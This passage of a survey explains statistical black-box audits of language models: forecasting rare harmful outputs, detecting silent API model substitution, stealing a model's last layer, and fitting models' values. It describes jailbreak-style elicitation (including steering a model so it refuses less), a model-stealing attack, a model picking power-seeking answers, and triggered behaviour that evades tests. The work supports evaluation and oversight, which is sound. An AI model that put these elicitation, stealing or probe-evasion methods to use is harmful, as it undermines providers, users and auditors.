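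The advantage was larger for forecasts of how many inputs would exceed a given elicitation probability. The average error was a factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for the baseline. For forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, made from 1,000 test inputs, the error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the baseline. This chance can be high even if each input is very unlikely to cause a failure. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 inputs that each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing one.

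Jones and colleagues also tested the method on a less hostile task. They varied the system prompt given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that it would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that gave it more power. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18.

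These forecasts all assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, which may not be true if attackers adapt to the model. If the riskiest inputs were ten times as common in traffic as in the test, the worked case's 1.7% forecast would apply to the top 1 in 10,000 inputs. The line also cannot predict a failure that needs a specific trigger, because ordinary inputs show no sign of it.

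A tester who sees only text usually can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶ with a hundred answers per input, and the line depends on such differences. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 sampled answers per request, counting any answer that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether some request would succeed more than half the time. However, they had to sample answers to 10,000 requests, and they tested only up to that scale.

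### Asking the same question many times

Repeated answers to the same prompt add little precision to an estimate of the behaviour rate, but they reveal more of the inputs that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench and then, in a separate run, 150 answers to each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% both times, but the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

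These results are consistent because the average does not depend on the number of answers per prompt. However, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *k* answers, 1 − (1 − *p(x)*)ᵏ, rises with *k*. If *p(x)* is 1%, this chance is 5% for five answers and 78% for 150. A count of failing prompts is therefore meaningful only if the number of answers per prompt is also known.

The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When they always took the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0%. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27.1%. With few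 answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but it complied with more once the number of answers passed 1,000.

Grading errors accumulate the same way. If a grader wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000, a prompt that never fails has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 answers. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, the automatic grader and a human agreed on 80% of 200 answers, and the human rejected about a fifth of the grader's flags. Some of the newly found failing prompts may therefore be false alarms. People should check at least the prompts with only one or two flags.

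Sampling every prompt many times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts without a failure so far would produce one later. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the first five answers, and used it to rank only prompts that it had not seen in training. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had not failed, 16.0% failed in the deeper run, compared with 40.8% of the tenth that the classifier ranked as riskiest. Ranking the prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. For Gemma, the failure rate rose only from 3.8% overall to 7.1% in the top tenth.

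This is an efficient way to find failures to fix. To estimate the overall rate from the extra answers, the tester would have to weight them, as in stratified sampling.

### Sampling rare answers more efficiently

Plain sampling becomes impractical for very small probabilities. Estimating a *p(x)* of 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million answers. Several new methods need far fewer, but most require white-box access.

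In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested four such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny models with one to four layers and estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. To get the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type.

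Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token, using gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output. They then weighted the results to correct for the bias this search introduced. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and calculated how much of that distribution lay in the region that produces the token. All four were more accurate than plain sampling, and the search methods were generally more accurate than the other two. But if a search finds no input that produces the token, its estimate is zero.

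Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by working in steps. Their method starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them with slight variations, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so keeping a tenth at each of nine steps gives one in a billion. The estimate is biased if the fitted distribution of internal states is wrong, and Parulekar and Liu tested the method only on the same kinds of tiny models. They also found that the best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. One of Wu and Hilton's methods tends to overestimate, which is an advantage if missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

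Other methods estimate the probability of a rare answer to one fixed input. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, which makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If half of the copy's answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimate for the original is 0.0001. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

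Making the unsafe version by changing the model's internal activity requires white-box access, but Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to make one. The weighting needs only the probability of each sampled answer under both models. An outside tester might therefore be able to use the approach if the interface returned log-probabilities for any text they supplied. Each estimate would still apply to only one exact wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

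*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) both adapt sampling techniques from statistical physics. Weighted ensemble sampling generates many answers in parallel and, every few tokens, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. It copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimated probability of failure is the sum of the weights of the failed answers. This estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it imprecise.

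Liu, Didier and colleagues got the best results by grouping answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a harmfulness score of the text so far. For one story prompt with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, this was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but the standard deviation of the estimates across runs was still larger than the probability itself. On three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. These comparisons used only five runs per request.

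The version that uses only the text score comes closest to a black-box method, because it only requires that the model can be made to continue an unfinished answer (prefill). Some recent commercial models do not allow this. The version was also less than half as efficient as plain sampling on the story prompt, and its errors on the three requests to Llama were between 32% and 61%.

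## Can a user tell whether the model behind an API has changed?

Most businesses use a language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The company running the model may change the weights, the system prompt or the hardware without changing the model's name. Black-box statistics are well suited to detecting such changes because a tester can sample directly from the distribution of answers. The tester doesn't need a grader, a list of right answers or a representative sample of traffic, since a difference in that distribution on any input shows that something in the system has changed.

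*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, which tested only primes, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The revised version added composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. These results are consistent with the June model calling nearly every number composite, which would get almost all the primes wrong but about half of a balanced set right. Either test shows that the answers had changed, but testing only primes makes the change look like a collapse in ability. The revised paper partly attributes the fall to GPT-4 responding less to instructions to reason step by step, and a workshop version, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time*, describes weaker instruction following as a common factor behind many of the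 changes.

Before blaming an update, a tester has to know how much a model's answers vary without one. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March version twice whether 19997 is prime, the second answer was more detailed than the first. The tester therefore needs two sets of answers from the old version, and has reason to suspect a change only if the new answers differ from those sets more than the sets differ from each other.

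### A two-sample test for text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. It has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts and sample several answers to each from the service.
2. Sample as many answers from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
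3. Choose a kernel, a function that takes two answers to the same prompt and returns a number for their similarity.
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD): the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets.
5. Pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recompute the MMD. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original one.

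If both sets come from the same distribution, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. The random splits show how far from zero it can get by chance.

Suppose the hospital library asks its assistant a yes-or-no question ten times and gets nine answers of "Yes" and one "No". A month later it gets four "Yes" and six "No". Let the kernel be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. In the first set, 80% of pairs match, compared with 46.7% in the second and 42% between the sets. The MMD is

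0.800 + 0.467 − 2 × 0.420 = 0.427.

About 5.7% of random splits of the 20 answers give a value at least this large, so the result is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. If there were 20 answers each time, in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.002.

The matching kernel is no use for long answers, because two paragraphs are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. The MMD then depends only on how often each token appears at each position. This makes the test efficient, but it can't detect models that differ only in how they combine tokens. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, their MMD is zero.

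To measure the test's power, meaning how often it detects a real change, Gao and colleagues altered five open models and had them continue passages from Wikipedia. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were not.

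Commercial services often return text without showing how the model split it into tokens, so an outside tester may have to compare characters instead, which is harder. When Gao and colleagues compared characters in tests of Llama 3.1 8B, they always detected a swap to a model from another family. But they detected a swap to an 8-bit version of the same model only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms.

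In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints (one provider's service for one model) from nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The test flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. At the 1% significance level used, chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 on average. Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

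### Any change, or a change that matters?

With enough data, a test for any difference will find differences that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then asked again with full stops after the initials. The model answered "Yes" 87.0% of the time without the full stops and 94.8% of the time with them. They collected 168,700 answers to each wording, but about 210 would have been enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. To avoid flagging such differences, they propose sampling several wordings that the user considers equivalent and reporting a difference only if the new result is far from all of them.

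Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead let the tester set a tolerance, ε. A scoring function first gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. The test is then a series of bets that the scores have changed by more than ε. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. For each prompt, the old and new models both answer, and the stake is multiplied by

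(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε),

where *b* and *b*′ are the scores of the old and new answers. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier rounds to tell the two models' scores apart. The tester reports a change if the stake reaches 20.

If the change is within the tolerance, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The method is therefore suitable for continuous monitoring. By contrast, a tester who repeats an ordinary 5% test every day will eventually flag a model that has not changed.

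The tolerance, ε, reduces the return on each bet. If the bets gain 1% per prompt before this reduction, the stake reaches 20 after about 300 prompts with no tolerance and about 490 with ε = 0.0038. If they gain only 0.3%, the same tolerance outweighs the gain and the stake shrinks.

A tolerance such as 0.0038 means little on its own, so Richter and colleagues derived it from a change they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance between the model's results with and without examples in the prompt. With the translation tolerance, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples. The test was also run with no tolerance on models whose safety training had been partly undone. Using up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost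 80% of the least altered ones, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It also misses any change that the scoring function doesn't measure.

A tester can also exclude unimportant differences by comparing only the meanings of answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for this called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. The tester samples answers before and after a change to the prompt or the model. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can calculate how similar any two answers are. The tester then compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between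 original and new answers. The distance between these two distributions is the effect size, and randomly reshuffling the answers gives a p-value.

Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question and told it to act in various roles. None of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, changed the answers significantly, but acting as a comedian or a peer reviewer did. Gemma 2 9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and for none of the other roles.

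This method ignores rewording, but with a large enough sample, even small changes in meaning will be statistically significant. With a small sample, the test may miss larger changes. When Rauba and colleagues compared several other models with GPT-4, only two gave significantly different answers. They note that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no change in meaning by the chosen measure of similarity.

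### Detecting a change from 15 tokens

Collecting hundreds of long answers is too expensive for checking many services every hour. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost by looking for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first tokens. They call these prompts border inputs.

The method relies on a low temperature. A model gives every token a score, and if two tokens are far ahead of the rest, the probability of the first is

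1 / (1 + exp(−*gap*/*T*)),

where *gap* is the difference between their scores and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the scores are tied and a small update changes the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is clearly ahead, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature.

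Exact ties for the most likely first token occur in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small variations in how the hardware runs the model. To find them, the tester sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then samples each of five such prompts 50 times as a reference. Each later check needs only three one-token answers per prompt, or 15 tokens in total. If all five prompts were still evenly tied, the chance that each would give the same token all three times is about 1 in 1,000.

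In controlled tests on nine small models, a randomly chosen altered model got a higher change score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly monitoring at this level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing black-box method, a low-temperature version of Gao and colleagues' test, would cost $67 a year to reach 88%.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog. It had started sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

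The method depends on a temperature setting, which some recent commercial models no longer accept. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78%.

### Auditing a reseller

Many customers buy access from a reseller that offers models from several companies through one API. A reseller can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models from features of their answers, such as correctness, formatting and the length of reasoning steps. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of answers from the official service. Across nine resellers selling GPT-5, the figure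 ranged from 13% to 97%. One reseller also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than the amount calculated from its published prices and reported usage.

Asking for arbitrary choices can work too, because models have different preferences even when told to choose at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They compare 50 answers to each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source, then combine the five results into one p-value. Among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the test clearly separated all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another from honest service. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they examined.

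But the audit can also reject a reseller that provides the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues tried changes such as asking for lowercase answers or a particular output format. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the audits under four changes they classed as moderate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, and passed at least 69% of the audits under each.

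*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that allows for such differences. Its null hypothesis is that the provider is running the claimed model in one of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary in temperature, precision, default system prompt and penalty for repeating words. The tester needs the weights of the claimed model, so the method works only for models whose weights are public.

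The tester sends each prompt once and runs the claimed model on the returned text to get the probability of every token. The tester then scores each answer by adding up how much more surprising its tokens are than the claimed model's own choices would be on average, and dividing this total by its standard deviation. An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the tester finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. A substitute model produces individual answers that stay surprising at any temperature. The tester raises an alarm if the number of answers scoring above 3 exceeds a set limit. To set the limit, the tester simulates many audits of an honest provider for each legitimate configuration, finds the count that only 5% of those audits exceed, and takes the highest count across configurations.

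Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, which served the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, within the 10% they had set as acceptable. They then simulated providers that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. For Qwen3.8-27B, the test detected the following shares of these simulated cases:

| Substitute for 10% of requests | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
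|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own service | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

For long answers, up to five out of 200 could look out of place without raising an alarm. A provider that substitutes 10% of answers replaces about 20 of the 200, so the test raises an alarm if about six of those look out of place. That is likely if the substitute is from another model family, but less so if it is the previous release of the same model. The last two rows of the table differ although both are for the same older model, run by two services, so detection depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as which model it is.

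When also required to accept every legitimate configuration, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. Allowing for harmless variation therefore greatly reduces a test's ability to detect substitution, unless the test can tell the two apart.

The results also depend on which configurations the tester accepts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the accepted configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. The full test flagged another provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on whether the customer expects the model alone or the model with the provider's prompt.

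### Finding the cause and the harm

A significant difference shows that two systems answer differently, but many things can cause that. Miao and colleagues state that their test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools, a search system or other changes to the service. The cause may also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

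A tester can narrow down which model produced the suspect answers by comparing them with stored answers from known models. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, choosing the best match among 15 candidates identified the substitute 98% of the time with five answers to each of the five prompts. But some candidate will always be the best match, even if the model is the right one and the answers changed because of a new system prompt.

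The size of a difference is also a poor guide to how harmful it is. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between two versions of a model explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In some cases the MMD was large because both versions failed nearly every problem, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. In Richter and colleagues' experiments, the most toxic version of Llama 3 had been trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

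An API can pass an audit even if the model behind it has changed. The change may be too small to detect with the sample used, or it may affect only inputs outside the probe set. A dishonest reseller may also recognise the probes and send only those to the real model.

If the library detects a change in its assistant, it still has to compare both versions on the same questions to find out whether the assistant now invents more references. The old version may no longer be available by then, so the library should save the assistant's answers to those questions in advance.

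## Which facts about a model's internals can be inferred from its answers?

To infer a specific fact about a model's internals, rather than just detect a change, the tester needs to know some structure that links the fact to the answers. The outputs can then reveal a number that the developer keeps secret. If the tester assumes the wrong structure, the same calculation still gives a number, and the tester may not notice that it is meaningless.

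### The width of a model

A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, the hidden vector, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden vector. Take a toy model with a width of two and five tokens, A to E. Call the two hidden numbers *g*₁ and *g*₂, and suppose that the scores are

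A = *g*₁, B = *g*₂, C = *g*₁ + *g*₂, D = 2*g*₁ − *g*₂, E = 3*g*₂ − *g*₁.

Four prompts might then give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is the second minus the first, and that the fourth is their sum. Every further prompt will give a combination of the first two rows. The rank, which is the number of independent rows, is therefore two, the same as the width. If the width were three, a third prompt would normally give a row that is not a combination of the first two.

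Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how far the rows spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values drop sharply once only rounding errors contribute to the spread, and the number of values before the drop gives an estimate of the model's width. For five of six open models, the estimate differed from the true width by at most one.

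The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but gave an estimate of 757. Carlini and colleagues found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The rank is a lower bound on the width, and equals it only if the hidden vectors and the last layer's weights use every available dimension.

Some commercial interfaces at the time gave users enough information about token probabilities to reconstruct the scores. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole last layer of both. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200. They told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

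Even a perfect reconstruction of the last layer leaves some ambiguity. In the toy model, swapping *g*₁ and *g*₂, along with their weights in all five formulas, would leave every score unchanged, so an outsider can't tell which hidden number is which. Any rotation of the hidden vector also leaves the scores unchanged, as long as the weights rotate with it.

In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) tested the method with added noise on a toy model of width 64. The estimated width stayed correct even when the noise was about as large as the scores, but the error in the reconstructed weights grew in proportion to the noise.

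In a second toy model, also of width 64, the rank was only 40 because an earlier layer had mapped eight underlying numbers onto a curved surface spanning 40 dimensions. Khilar could detect this by looking at small patches of the surface, which had only seven or eight dimensions. The outputs therefore revealed something about the earlier layer, but not its weights, since Khilar could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of the layer's matrices without changing any output.

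With a stronger assumption, a tester can learn to imitate a model's entire behaviour. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume that the probability of every possible continuation is a weighted sum of the same *S* numbers, computed from the text so far. They prove that an algorithm can learn a close copy of any such model by choosing openings and sampling the model's continuations. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with *S*, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the required accuracy.

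The theorem covers hidden Markov models, a simple type of language model. It would apply efficiently to a modern language model only if *S* were small. A narrow last layer does not guarantee a small *S*, because it restricts only the scores for the next token. Even when the theorem applies, it yields a model that copies the original's behaviour but may work quite differently inside.

### Which inputs a system uses

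Suppose the hospital library wants to know whether its assistant uses a patient's age when it answers questions about doses. The library can change the age and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the assistant may be ignoring the age, or it may be giving a stock answer that ignores everything about the patient.

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, worked out how many such changes a test needs. Their example is a task for vision–language models, which accept images or video as well as text. The model watches a droplet fall past a ruler and reports its speed. The right answer is the product of three inputs: the distance in pixels that the droplet moves per frame (*m*), the number of millimetres per pixel according to the ruler (*c*), and the frame rate given in the prompt (*φ*). Khanbayov and colleagues assume that the model's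 answer has the form

speed = κ × *m*^θ₁ × *c*^θ₂ × *φ*^θ₃,

where κ is a constant. An exponent of 1 means that the model uses the input correctly, and 0 means that it ignores the input. If a test multiplies the inputs by *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the answer changes by a factor *r*, with

log *r* = θ₁ log *a*₁ + θ₂ log *a*₂ + θ₃ log *a*₃.

Each test therefore gives one equation, and finding three unknown exponents takes three independent ones. Khanbayov and colleagues used three changes: relabelling the ruler, resizing the whole picture with the ruler in it, and stating a different frame rate. The table shows the factor by which each change, if it were a doubling, would multiply the answers of four kinds of model.

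| Model | Ruler labels doubled | Picture enlarged | Frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column can't distinguish a model that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores everything. Multiplying the labels by ten instead of two would not help, since neither model would change its answer. In general, a test of *n* inputs needs at least *n* changes whose logarithms span the input space, meaning that the tester could not predict the effect of any change from the others.

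Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated the highest average score a model could get without looking at the ruler. They asked each model how many millimetres separated marks on the ruler, and used the original, halved and doubled labels equally often. A model that always gives the same number can be right in at most one of these three conditions, so it can't average more than one third.

Khanbayov and colleagues ran the experiment on 27 clips with three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one correct reading in 240, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B gave none in 243. The marks were 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm) apart, but the models nearly always answered with a round number such as 1 mm. Khanbayov and colleagues had also first mistaken the ruler for a millimetre one. When told to ignore the video and always report the true original spacing, each model scored exactly one third, far higher than any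 of them scored when free to use the video.

Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B went through all three changes, and its answers did not fit the assumed formula. Its reported speed fell by about 20% both when the ruler labels were halved and when they were doubled. Halving implies an exponent of 0.33 for the ruler, and doubling implies −0.31. No single exponent fits both, so the theorem can't establish which inputs this model uses. The results do show that the model failed to convert the ruler's labels into a correct speed, because that conclusion doesn't depend on a formula for the model's behaviour.

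Giving the models the ruler's scale in words did not produce the expected pattern of changes either, so reading rulers is not their only difficulty. They may also be bad at converting pixels to millimetres, or the mixture of text and video may have impaired their performance. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an auditor can find flaws in a model from its predictions alone. They trained and audited eight clinical prediction models, not language models, using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. The models ranged from logistic regressions to neural networks and used 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, to predict how a patient would be doing six months later.

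Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could invent patients and get the model's predicted log-odds for them, but it could not see the model itself. Liu and Yang judged its reports by rules they had fixed in advance.

| Planted flaw | Effect on the predictions | Audits that found it |
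|---|---|---|
| Underrated group | Log-odds 1.0 too low for patients with a certain combination of features | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | A known risk factor lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Log-odds jump by 1.0 at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

These were large errors, since a shift of −1.0 in log-odds lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The three misses were all on the same model, a logistic regression for death in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest effect they reversed, originally 0.29 in log-odds, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits are only as informative as 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the 96% success rate is 80% to 99%.

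A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. It had the advantage of a list of known risk factors, and they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the experiment doesn't show how often the auditor would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed. Most of these described something real but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang set, usually a small step in a model whose predictions are made of steps. Another 164 reports (15% of the total) described something the check could not find in the model at all. The auditor nearly always listed a planted flaw first when it found one. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, so a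 problem at the top of the list was not good evidence of a serious flaw.

These models were easy to test because they have 25 known inputs and always return the same number for the same patient. An auditor can therefore vary one input at a time and measure the effect. GPT-6 Astra used such measurements to write formulas that explained, on average, 97.6% of the variance in the models' predictions, although a typical formula had 128 terms. The hospital library's assistant, by contrast, accepts any text and returns a random draw from its possible answers.

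Even here, the auditor learned what the system computes but not where in the system the computation happens. Liu and Yang's software added each flaw to the model's prediction before returning it, leaving the weights unchanged. A flaw in the weights with the same effect would have produced identical predictions, so auditing the predictions could not have distinguished the two.

An accurate description of a model can also be wrong about patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms together raising the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

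### Values fitted to forced choices

Researchers have also tried to infer what language models value from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which outcome it preferred and required it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

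They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

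Suppose three outcomes have means of 0, 1 and 2 and variances of 0.5. The second then beats the first in 84% of choices, and the third beats the second equally often. The fit predicts that the third will beat the first 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fitting and found that the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

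The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 1,000 fitted numbers are enough to predict most of the choices between them. This would not be possible if the choices were random or circular. The model could choose consistently because it has something like goals of its own, or because it reproduces the way people usually write about such outcomes.

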